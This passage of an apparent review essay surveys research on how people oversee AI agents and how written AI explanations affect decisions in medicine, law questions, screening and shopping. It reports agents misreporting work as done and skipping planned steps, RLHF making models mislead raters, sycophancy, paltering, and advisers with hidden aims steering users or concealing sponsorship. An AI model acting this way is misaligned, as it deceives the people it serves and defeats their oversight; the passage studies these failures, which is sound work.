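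People outside a laboratory can choose how much to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They did most of their checking afterwards and relied on several shortcuts.

Some people treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. One said of the steps after the plan, "I don't care what it does in between." Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading, but in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents never carried out about 28% of their planned steps.

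Many people took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are stronger evidence than a plan if someone has confirmed that they ran and that they cover what matters. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the finished code to the wrong place.

Developers also skimmed summaries for anything odd. One compared the agent's changes with its stated reasons and was satisfied if they matched. This check can miss an error that appears in both. Some developers simply trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although different models often make the same mistakes.

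The developers were stricter when other people depended on the code. One read and approved every line of that code, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company. They were interviewed in mid-2025, when they were mostly giving agents small tasks. Careful review was slow even for these small tasks. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting and pointed out that the code needs reviewing again every time the agent fixes something.

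## Experiments on written explanations and decision quality

Someone who reads a written explanation of a single prediction usually has only the case and the text, whereas a summary of an agent's work comes with a trace to compare it with. Experiments on explanations of single predictions seem to contradict each other. Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points in one experiment but hardly changed in others, although people in those followed the AI more often.

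### Pooled results

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, and whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Even people who improve greatly with AI advice fall short by this measure if the AI alone would have done better.

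In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles to measure what explanations add to AI advice. All the studies involved decisions with a right and a wrong answer. People given AI advice with an explanation outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people given the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 0.09 would amount to about 1.4 points.

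Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which could come from unclear random assignment or from dropping participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero.

These studies tested feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases, so they don't show how a fluent paragraph from a language model would affect decisions. Pooled accuracy figures also don't separate how often people accepted wrong advice from how often they accepted correct advice, although some individual experiments do.

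### A separate explainer for skin photographs

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested an explainer agent separate from the advising model. The advising model, an image classifier, labelled a photograph as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or nevus, a harmless mole. GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images, then wrote reasons supporting the label, but these could not show how the classifier had reached it.

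The 623 participants had no medical training. Each judged 12 photographs with and without the AI, and the researchers picked the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the label and the classifier's confidence. The others saw the label with a heat map of the important areas, with similar photographs, or with GPT-4V's explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without AI:

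| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain in every row. This suggests that the more persuasive displays made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

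The overall effect therefore depends on how often the AI is right. With ten right labels and two wrong ones, the first two columns imply

explanation: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7 points

label alone: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) ÷ 12 ≈ 4.7 points

which agrees with the measured totals apart from rounding. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the explanation adds 4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*) points to the effect of the label. This is zero when *p* is 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 0.58, so with a less accurate AI people would do better without the explanation.

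By that point, however, they would do even better without the AI. At the measured rates, the label alone improves on unaided judgement only if the AI is right more than 63% of the time, and the label with an explanation does so only if the AI is right more than 61% of the time. A developer who looked at average accuracy would therefore favour the explanation for any classifier accurate enough to help, even though the explanation leads people to accept more of the AI's errors. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a less accurate AI in the same way.

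Average accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Per 100 photographs at the study's error rate, the explanation prevents about four mistakes when the AI is right and adds one when it is wrong. The explanation is worthwhile unless the added mistake is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as each one prevented, and a missed melanoma could easily be. Most of the benefit from AI in this study came from recognising harmless moles. Accuracy rose by about 11 points on those and 6 points overall. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point.

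The differences between the displays are less certain than they appear in the table. After statistical adjustment, the explanation caused 4.8 points of extra harm when the AI was wrong (interval 0.3 to 9.3), and the overall gains did not differ significantly between the displays. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a different title. The published figures are much the same, about 13% and 21%, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

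Participants could compare the explanation with the photograph, but few would have known how to apply the criteria in it. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is often a matter of degree. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and lay people did not seem to notice when one was poor. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, lay people were 11.7 points more accurate with GPT-4V's text than with an equally poor heat map.

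### Physicians and the order of advice

The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points when they used it.

Written explanations did not help the physicians more than the label. Their accuracy rose 25.8 points with the label and confidence alone and 17.7 points with GPT-4V's text, although the difference could be due to chance. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports the same ranking from the published study. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with GPT-4V's text and 0.08 without AI.

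Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. The researchers interpret this as resilience, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose because they were right only 11.5% of the time. If that rate held for the cases where the AI was wrong, accepting every error would have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 percentage points, about half the drop among lay people.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The researchers classed people as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more such people among the students. But this measure partly reflects skill. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right each time would get two cases where the AI was wrong both wrong 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. So it isn't surprising that deferential people were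 less accurate before they saw any advice.

Half of the participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered with it hidden. According to the preprint, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either population, but it did affect deference. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when GPT-4V's explanation came first. Columbia DBMI reports that the published study also found more deference among physicians who saw the advice first, particularly when a language model explained it. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first also led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. These results support asking physicians to commit to a diagnosis first as a precaution against AI errors, but not as a way to raise average accuracy.

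### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, found that radiologists did better with explanations. GPT-4 wrote both the diagnoses and the explanations for 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Then 101 radiologists in the United States made their own diagnoses. A control group had no AI help. The others saw a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

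With step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the short answer. The ranked list gave no significant improvement over working without AI.

The radiologists could check much of the reasoning against the case description. In one case, GPT-4 diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread, and cited the mass on the scan, the growths in the liver and the patient's long-standing blindness, all of which were in the description. It also listed the removal of the eye under "pathological confirmation", but a careful reader could have noticed that the description gave no result from the tissue.

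However, the groups did not receive equally good advice, because asking for step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4's answers as well as its explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the short answer and 65% with the first diagnosis on the list.

The published follow rates give a rough idea of how much that one case matters. Radiologists accepted about 90% of the correct diagnoses and rejected about 70% of the wrong ones. They may not always have found the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, so their accuracy on cases where GPT-4 was wrong was somewhere between 0% and 70%. Turning one wrong diagnosis in 20 into a right one would add between 5% × (90 − 70) and 5% × (90 − 0), so the better advice could account for 1 to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference.

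The researchers tried to remove the effect of better advice in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage. When they included only cases where all three formats were right or all three wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, with no significant effect. The second comparison leaves out the cases where the advice probably made the most difference.

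Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists assess GPT-4's advice, but the rates at which radiologists followed the advice offer little support for this. They accepted 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw the short answer. With step-by-step reasoning, they also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained an error (94.0%) than when it didn't (90.8%). They may have judged the diagnosis directly from the scan, or used the reasoning mainly as reassurance.

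The ranked list reduced radiologists' ability to catch errors the most. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they accepted it 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five named diagnoses looks complete, so people stop considering others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group, including the one given step-by-step reasoning.

### Law school questions and visual puzzles

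The largest benefit from explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered the questions and explained its own answers. The researchers chose hard questions, six that it answered correctly and four that it got wrong. Twenty students saw each display:

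| What students saw | Agreed when AI right | Found the right answer when AI wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were 24 percentage points more accurate than students who saw only the prediction. Of that gain, 16 points came from accepting more correct answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The students with ChatGPT-5's explanations were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. If they behaved the same way with a better model, they would lose that advantage once the model was right more than about 81% of the time, because they would still reject 11% of its correct answers.

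These students could check the explanation unusually easily because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about each of the four options. Even when it chose the wrong option, students could compare its comments on that option with its comments on the right one. Readers can't make this comparison when an explanation gives reasons only for the chosen answer.

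The evidence on error-catching is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Every student saw the same four wrong answers, so each percentage in the third column comes from 80 decisions on four questions. The paper also gives identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in correcting errors, which is probably a copying mistake. If so, it is unclear whether the second difference was significant. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the predictions themselves helped the students.

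The same researchers also had 100 students each attempt ten visual puzzles, in which they worked out the missing picture in a pattern. The AI was again right on six. Students' accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, with no significant difference between the prediction alone and any form of added support. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2% of its correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw another model's probabilities instead corrected 37.5%. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups were correcting different models' mistakes.

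A smaller study of the same type of puzzle separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. The 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a language model's explanation or a heat map. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). Seeing the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was then 48.8%.

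### When people follow more but decide no better

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. GPT-4o predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. The researchers told it to give its prediction first and then its reasons, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. A fourth group saw only the prediction. The 320 participants, recruited online, each made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

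Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase this further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. About 30% of people beat the AI with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% to 24% with the two persuasive styles, but this difference was not significant.

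Readers could check almost nothing in these explanations. They could confirm that a student had missed two days of school, but they couldn't determine from the table whether the student would pass. The loan experiment had the same limitation and a similar result.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment conducted during a health-project competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 entries should go on to the next round. They worked without AI help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and GPT-4's reasons for it.

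Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who had AI assistance were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions beyond what the recommendations alone achieved. The researchers also found some evidence that the explanations led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries.

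The versions of this research differ on whether explanations help. In the 2025 version, both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone. In a newer version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The newer version also reports a substantial rise in wrongly rejected entries. These are entries that an independent expert panel would have let through, though nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

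### The experiments compared

The table shows how adding an explanation changed decisions, compared with giving people the AI's answer alone or, for the radiologists, a short answer:

| Task | Who explained | Who decided | Could readers check the reasons? | Effect on accuracy | Effect on handling AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | Separate model | 623 lay people | Hardly | +2.9 points, not significant | Worse |
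| Skin diseases | Separate model | 153 physicians | Partly | −8.1 points, not significant | No clear change |
| Radiology | Advising model | 101 radiologists | Largely | +7.2 points, partly from better advice | No clear change |
| LSAT questions | Advising model | 80 students | Yes | +24.0 points | Better |
| Visual puzzles | Advising model | 100 students | Yes, with effort | No significant change | Possibly worse |
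| Income and exam results | Advising model | 320 lay people | No | No significant change | Probably worse |
| Innovation screening | Advising model | 228 evaluators | Facts yes, opinions no | No improvement | Worse for rejections |

Only the skin studies used a separate explainer. In the other experiments, a language model justified its own answer, and none of them tested whether the justification reflected how the model reached that answer. No study compared the two arrangements on the same task, so the table can't show which is safer. None of the experiments used a model that reads another model's internals.

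### Whether readers can check the reasons

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer, and much of the table fits this account. Error-catching improved most clearly on the LSAT questions, where readers could compare each reason with the text. Errors became more persuasive where readers could check little, as with the moles and the income predictions.

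Evaluators in the innovation experiment applied both factual criteria, which they could check in the application, and criteria that called for an opinion about quality. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the research by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that explanations made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI on factual criteria. On matters of opinion, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Differences between populations or models can't explain why the effect varied between the two kinds of criteria, because the same people used the same model for both.

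The visual puzzles fit this pattern less well, since the picture contains everything needed to check an answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers have to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions, which takes effort, much like following the written routes in the maze experiments. Whether explanations help may therefore depend on how easily people can check the reasons. The quality of the explanations may also have mattered, because Claude sometimes miscounted the shapes and the researchers had to add the counts to its instructions.

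The account doesn't fully explain the LSAT result either. Students could check both an expert's explanation and ChatGPT-5's against the question, yet they reached 55.5% accuracy with the expert's and 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's. The two explanations differed in content and wording, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The account also has difficulty explaining why the radiologists, who could check most of what GPT-4 wrote, caught its errors about equally often with and without detailed reasoning.

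### Expertise and time

Training seems to protect people only where it gives them a way to check the answer. The medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same photographs. Xu and colleagues suggest that a physician tests the explanation against a diagnosis already in mind, while a lay person uses it to form one. But in the innovation experiment, the 72 experts responded to the explanations in much the same way as the 156 other evaluators. Knowing a field well isn't enough to tell whether an untried project deserves a chance, so an expert may be little better equipped than a novice to challenge a fluent argument.

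Even experts who have a way to check can make serious mistakes. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, but still accepted most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of GPT-4's ranked lists. The LSAT students show that people without professional training can benefit from an explanation if the evidence is in front of them. An organisation therefore can't assume that an explainer is safe just because only professionals will read it.

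Time pressure is a common explanation for over-reliance, but none of these experiments tested it properly by randomly giving some people less time than others. Evaluators who screen many entries quickly might well use a coherent explanation as a shortcut. In a working paper, Lane and Boussioux (2025) link the effect to the high cognitive load of rapid screening.

The available evidence suggests that more time alone isn't enough to make people's decisions more accurate. In Marusich and colleagues' study, people who read extremely persuasive explanations took the longest to decide and were no more accurate. They could not have learned whether the prediction was right by reading more, and the same was true in the loan experiment, where the sessions were also long.

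Time spent on a decision may matter more when there is something to find. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and the length of both GPT-4's outputs and the radiologists' answers, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from closer attention, although this kind of adjustment can also remove part of the explanation's real effect.

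Mouse-tracking data from the innovation experiment support the same conclusion. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if the recommendation came with reasons. But evaluators who already doubted a recommendation would probably have looked at it more closely, so their doubts may have led to the extra clicks rather than the other way around.

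## How explanations mislead

An explanation can mislead in four ways. The explainer may deceive deliberately, though in most of the experiments described so far, no one set out to deceive the people who accepted wrong recommendations. An honest explainer can also find reasons for a wrong output, or write true sentences that leave a false impression. Training on human approval can make an explainer more convincing without making it more accurate. Several of these can happen at once, but they call for different safeguards. The evidence comes from separate explainers and from models that justify their own advice, not from models that read another model's internals.

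### Reasons for a wrong output

An explainer agent is usually told to explain a recommendation, not to judge whether it is right. It therefore looks for facts that support the recommendation, even if the recommendation is wrong. Most loan applications, for example, contain facts on both sides. The explainer can cite an applicant's steady employment if the advising model approves the loan, or the same applicant's short credit history if the model refuses it. Both facts are true, and either explanation follows the instruction. In the dermatology experiment, explanations that GPT-4V wrote this way made wrong labels more persuasive.

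How much a convincing explanation should raise an officer's confidence depends on how often the explainer also writes one for a wrong recommendation. Let *p* be the probability that the advising model is right, *a* the share of right recommendations that get a convincing explanation and *b* the share of wrong ones that do. Then

probability that a convincingly explained recommendation is right = *p* × *a* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

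Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the explainer makes a convincing case for 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. A convincingly explained recommendation is then right 81% of the time, so the explanation tells the officer almost nothing about whether the recommendation is right. If the explainer could make a convincing case for only 30% of the wrong recommendations, the figure would be 93%. An explainer that writes better can therefore make explanations less informative, because it can argue convincingly for more of the wrong recommendations.

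AI agents can also slant their own analyses. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimated how an exposure affected disease risk. The framing either fitted or contradicted what a model would expect. The language model GLM-5.2 reached the same conclusion in every run when the exposure was alcohol, but reached that conclusion in only 12% of runs under the framing that contradicted expectations.

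The agent could choose which variables to adjust for, including those measured after the exposure, such as medication use, which can hide part of the effect. When the instructions specified that the aim was to measure the total effect, the gap between the framings fell from 88 to 72 percentage points. It fell to 54 when the instructions also named the variables measured after the exposure. The framing still mattered a great deal, even though clearer instructions left the agent less room for choice. These agents were at least free to reach either conclusion, whereas an agent explaining a finished recommendation usually isn't.

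### True sentences that leave a false impression

In an invented example, an applicant's predicted risk of default is 4 points below average. Four inputs lower the risk by 6, 5, 5 and 4 points, and eight others raise it by 2 points each. A paragraph limited to the four most influential inputs would mention only those that lower the risk. An officer reading it would probably think the applicant very safe, although the eight missing inputs cancel four-fifths of the reduction. The paragraph would still get a perfect score from He and Martens's checks, because everything in it matches the SHAP table. Only someone who checked the table for inputs missing from the paragraph would find the problem.

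Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, measured how much an honest but one-sided case can sway experts. They had 50 analysts use Anthropic's Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agent had to argue without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

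The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But an analyst who hears only the best case for one option may think the choice is clearer than it is. The coin flips also made the agents' preferences cancel out across the group. In ordinary use, though, many analysts might rely on the same model and lean the same way without knowing it.

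A summary can change a reader's overall impression even when no one has told the model to favor a side. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that language models changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. In an experiment with 70 people, those who read AI summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The researchers suggest that models give too much weight to the beginning of a text, so a summary may omit a complaint near the end of a review. The experiment used reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, so the effect may differ for more balanced ones.

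When a model explains its answer, it can leave out something that influenced it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added a user's bias or random words to a prompt, then checked whether the explanation mentioned the addition. Without special training, models rarely mentioned the influence of the user's bias. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, made them more likely to mention it. It also made their explanations shorter, perhaps because a short explanation is less likely to mention an influence that wasn't there.

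### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they preferred. Raters can reward only what they notice, so a wrong answer that looks right earns as much approval as a right one. The model may therefore become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

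In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training procedure, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading-comprehension test and 18.3% on programming problems, although no one had trained the model to deceive. A detection method designed for models deliberately trained to deceive did not work on this one. The time limits probably made errors easier to miss, but loan officers and other decision-makers are often in a hurry too.

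*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the number of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80% of all responses. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead). A model can therefore learn to omit inconvenient facts because people like the result.

People also like to hear that they are right. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that language models were on average 49% more likely than humans to affirm a user's existing view. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that users who received affirming advice became more convinced they were right and still preferred the agreeable models. That research concerned personal advice, but a loan officer who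 rates explanations might likewise prefer an explainer that supports their first impression. Such an explainer would be a poor check on the officer's mistakes.

People who know about this tendency can only partly correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a theoretical model of an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. Sophisticated users allow for the predictable tilt in its advice, but they still learn less because the advice varies less with the facts. For example, an officer who knows that an explainer calls nearly every application "well supported" can ignore the phrase, but still can't tell which applications deserved it.

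How explanations affect people's decisions depends on what the training rewards. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training that rewards explanations that lead people to good decisions instead of ones that please them. In a randomised experiment, people with these explanations were right 63.7% of the time, more than 8% better than with explanations from other training methods, including one that rewards correct answers and one that uses another AI's ratings. Training can therefore make explanations more useful, although average accuracy doesn't measure how often people caught errors.

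### Operators who want people misled

An operator who wants to deceive people may not need a deceptive explainer. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3 complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". To get deceptive explanations, they supplied the wrong verdict, and GPT-3 generated reasons for it, as an honest explainer does when given a wrong output.

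The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. For headlines, the results were:

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a deceptive verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
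| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanation therefore increased the damage by a little over 40% in both cases. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be the reason. Another possibility is that many people's first ratings were roughly correct, so honest explanations could not change them as much.

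The trivia results deserve more caution. One published example labels the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and the correct explanation, that it is bright orange, as deceptive. The researchers also selected the most coherent explanations, which may have been better than what GPT-3 usually produced. However, newer models write far better explanations without such selection.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advisers with a hidden aim. *PNAS* published the final version on 14 September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Every decision had one best option and three worse ones. When the decision was about a product,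 one of the worse options didn't exist, another exceeded the budget, and the third had a low price but expensive subscription fees.

People rated the options, talked to one of three advisers based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral adviser was told to help. The second was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. All three were also given the person's personality traits.

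According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), AI advisers with a hidden aim shifted people's preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Adding psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect. A satisfaction survey would have given the operator's customers little warning, because most people in the financial scenarios still called these advisers helpful. The figures were 86.8% for the adviser with only a hidden aim, 78.9% for the one that also used tactics, and 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

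The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reports that people chose unfavourable options "five to eight times more often", but that figure refers to odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If the share of people who preferred bad options rose from 30% to 68%, the odds would increase fivefold, but the share would only slightly more than double.

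The adviser in this experiment both made and justified the recommendations, so the results don't show how much the justifications contributed. They also don't show what would happen if a separate explainer with a hidden aim described an honest model's advice. The decisions were hypothetical too, so people risked nothing by choosing badly.

An experiment on book shopping comes closer to isolating the effect of the arguments. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue with a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked people whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. The detection score is the share of each person's named books that were sponsored, averaged across people, with zero for anyone who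 noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

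Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot with neutral descriptions did not lead significantly more people to choose a sponsored book than a search engine did. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled. Warning people and labelling the books did not significantly reduce this effect. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot was arguing.

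The chatbot rarely invented claims outright. It mostly praised sponsored books and described the others briefly and flatly or with added caveats. Sales were most closely associated with neglecting the alternatives in this way. Because the models chose their own strategies in each conversation, the association doesn't prove that neglect caused people's choices, but it suggests that an operator can mislead people largely through omission.

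It is less clear that the shoppers were worse off. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was no worse on average than any other. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people who had faced persuasion kept their books about as often as other shoppers. About 5 percentage points fewer kept them after learning about the promotion.

SoylentNews describes a test of 23 language models told to prefer a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, or more. Eighteen recommended it more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it in only 28% of cases, but never disclosed the sponsorship when it did. Qwen 3 Next withheld prices in 24% of cases when the comparison was unfavourable to the sponsor.

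AI agents can also give bad advice that benefits a seller without an operator telling them to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) gave 13 agents access to personal information such as a user's emails and asked them to choose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Given identical requests, eight systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users, and some did so even when the user asked for the cheapest option. Slama, Souly and colleagues similarly found, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, that five models gave donation advice that matched their own preferences without being told to. An explainer's advice can therefore be slanted even if an organisation reads its instructions and finds no hidden aim.

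### Explanations and apparent fairness

An accurate explanation can also mislead people about which recommendations to reject. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a 2024 study of this problem by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl. An AI system predicted whether the subject of each of 134,436 biographies was a teacher or a professor. Participants then read biographies with some of the words behind the prediction highlighted. The highlighted words were either relevant to the job, such as "research" and "schools", or related to gender, such as "he" and "she".

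People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others, and De-Arteaga says the explanations did not make people's decisions fairer either.

When an explanation highlights the word "she", it suggests that the model used gender, but not that the prediction is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and people override an extra 4.5 predictions in every 100 without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, they correct 0.9 errors and create 3.6 new ones. Someone might still reject a prediction on principle because it relied on gender, but that is a different aim from improving accuracy, and an organisation should decide which it wants.

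People can wrongly conclude that a model is fair when the highlighted words all look relevant to the job. The model may infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college, and the explanation may not show this. Operators can also manipulate attribution methods to hide what a model uses. An explanation that doesn't mention gender is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

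### The illusion of explanatory depth

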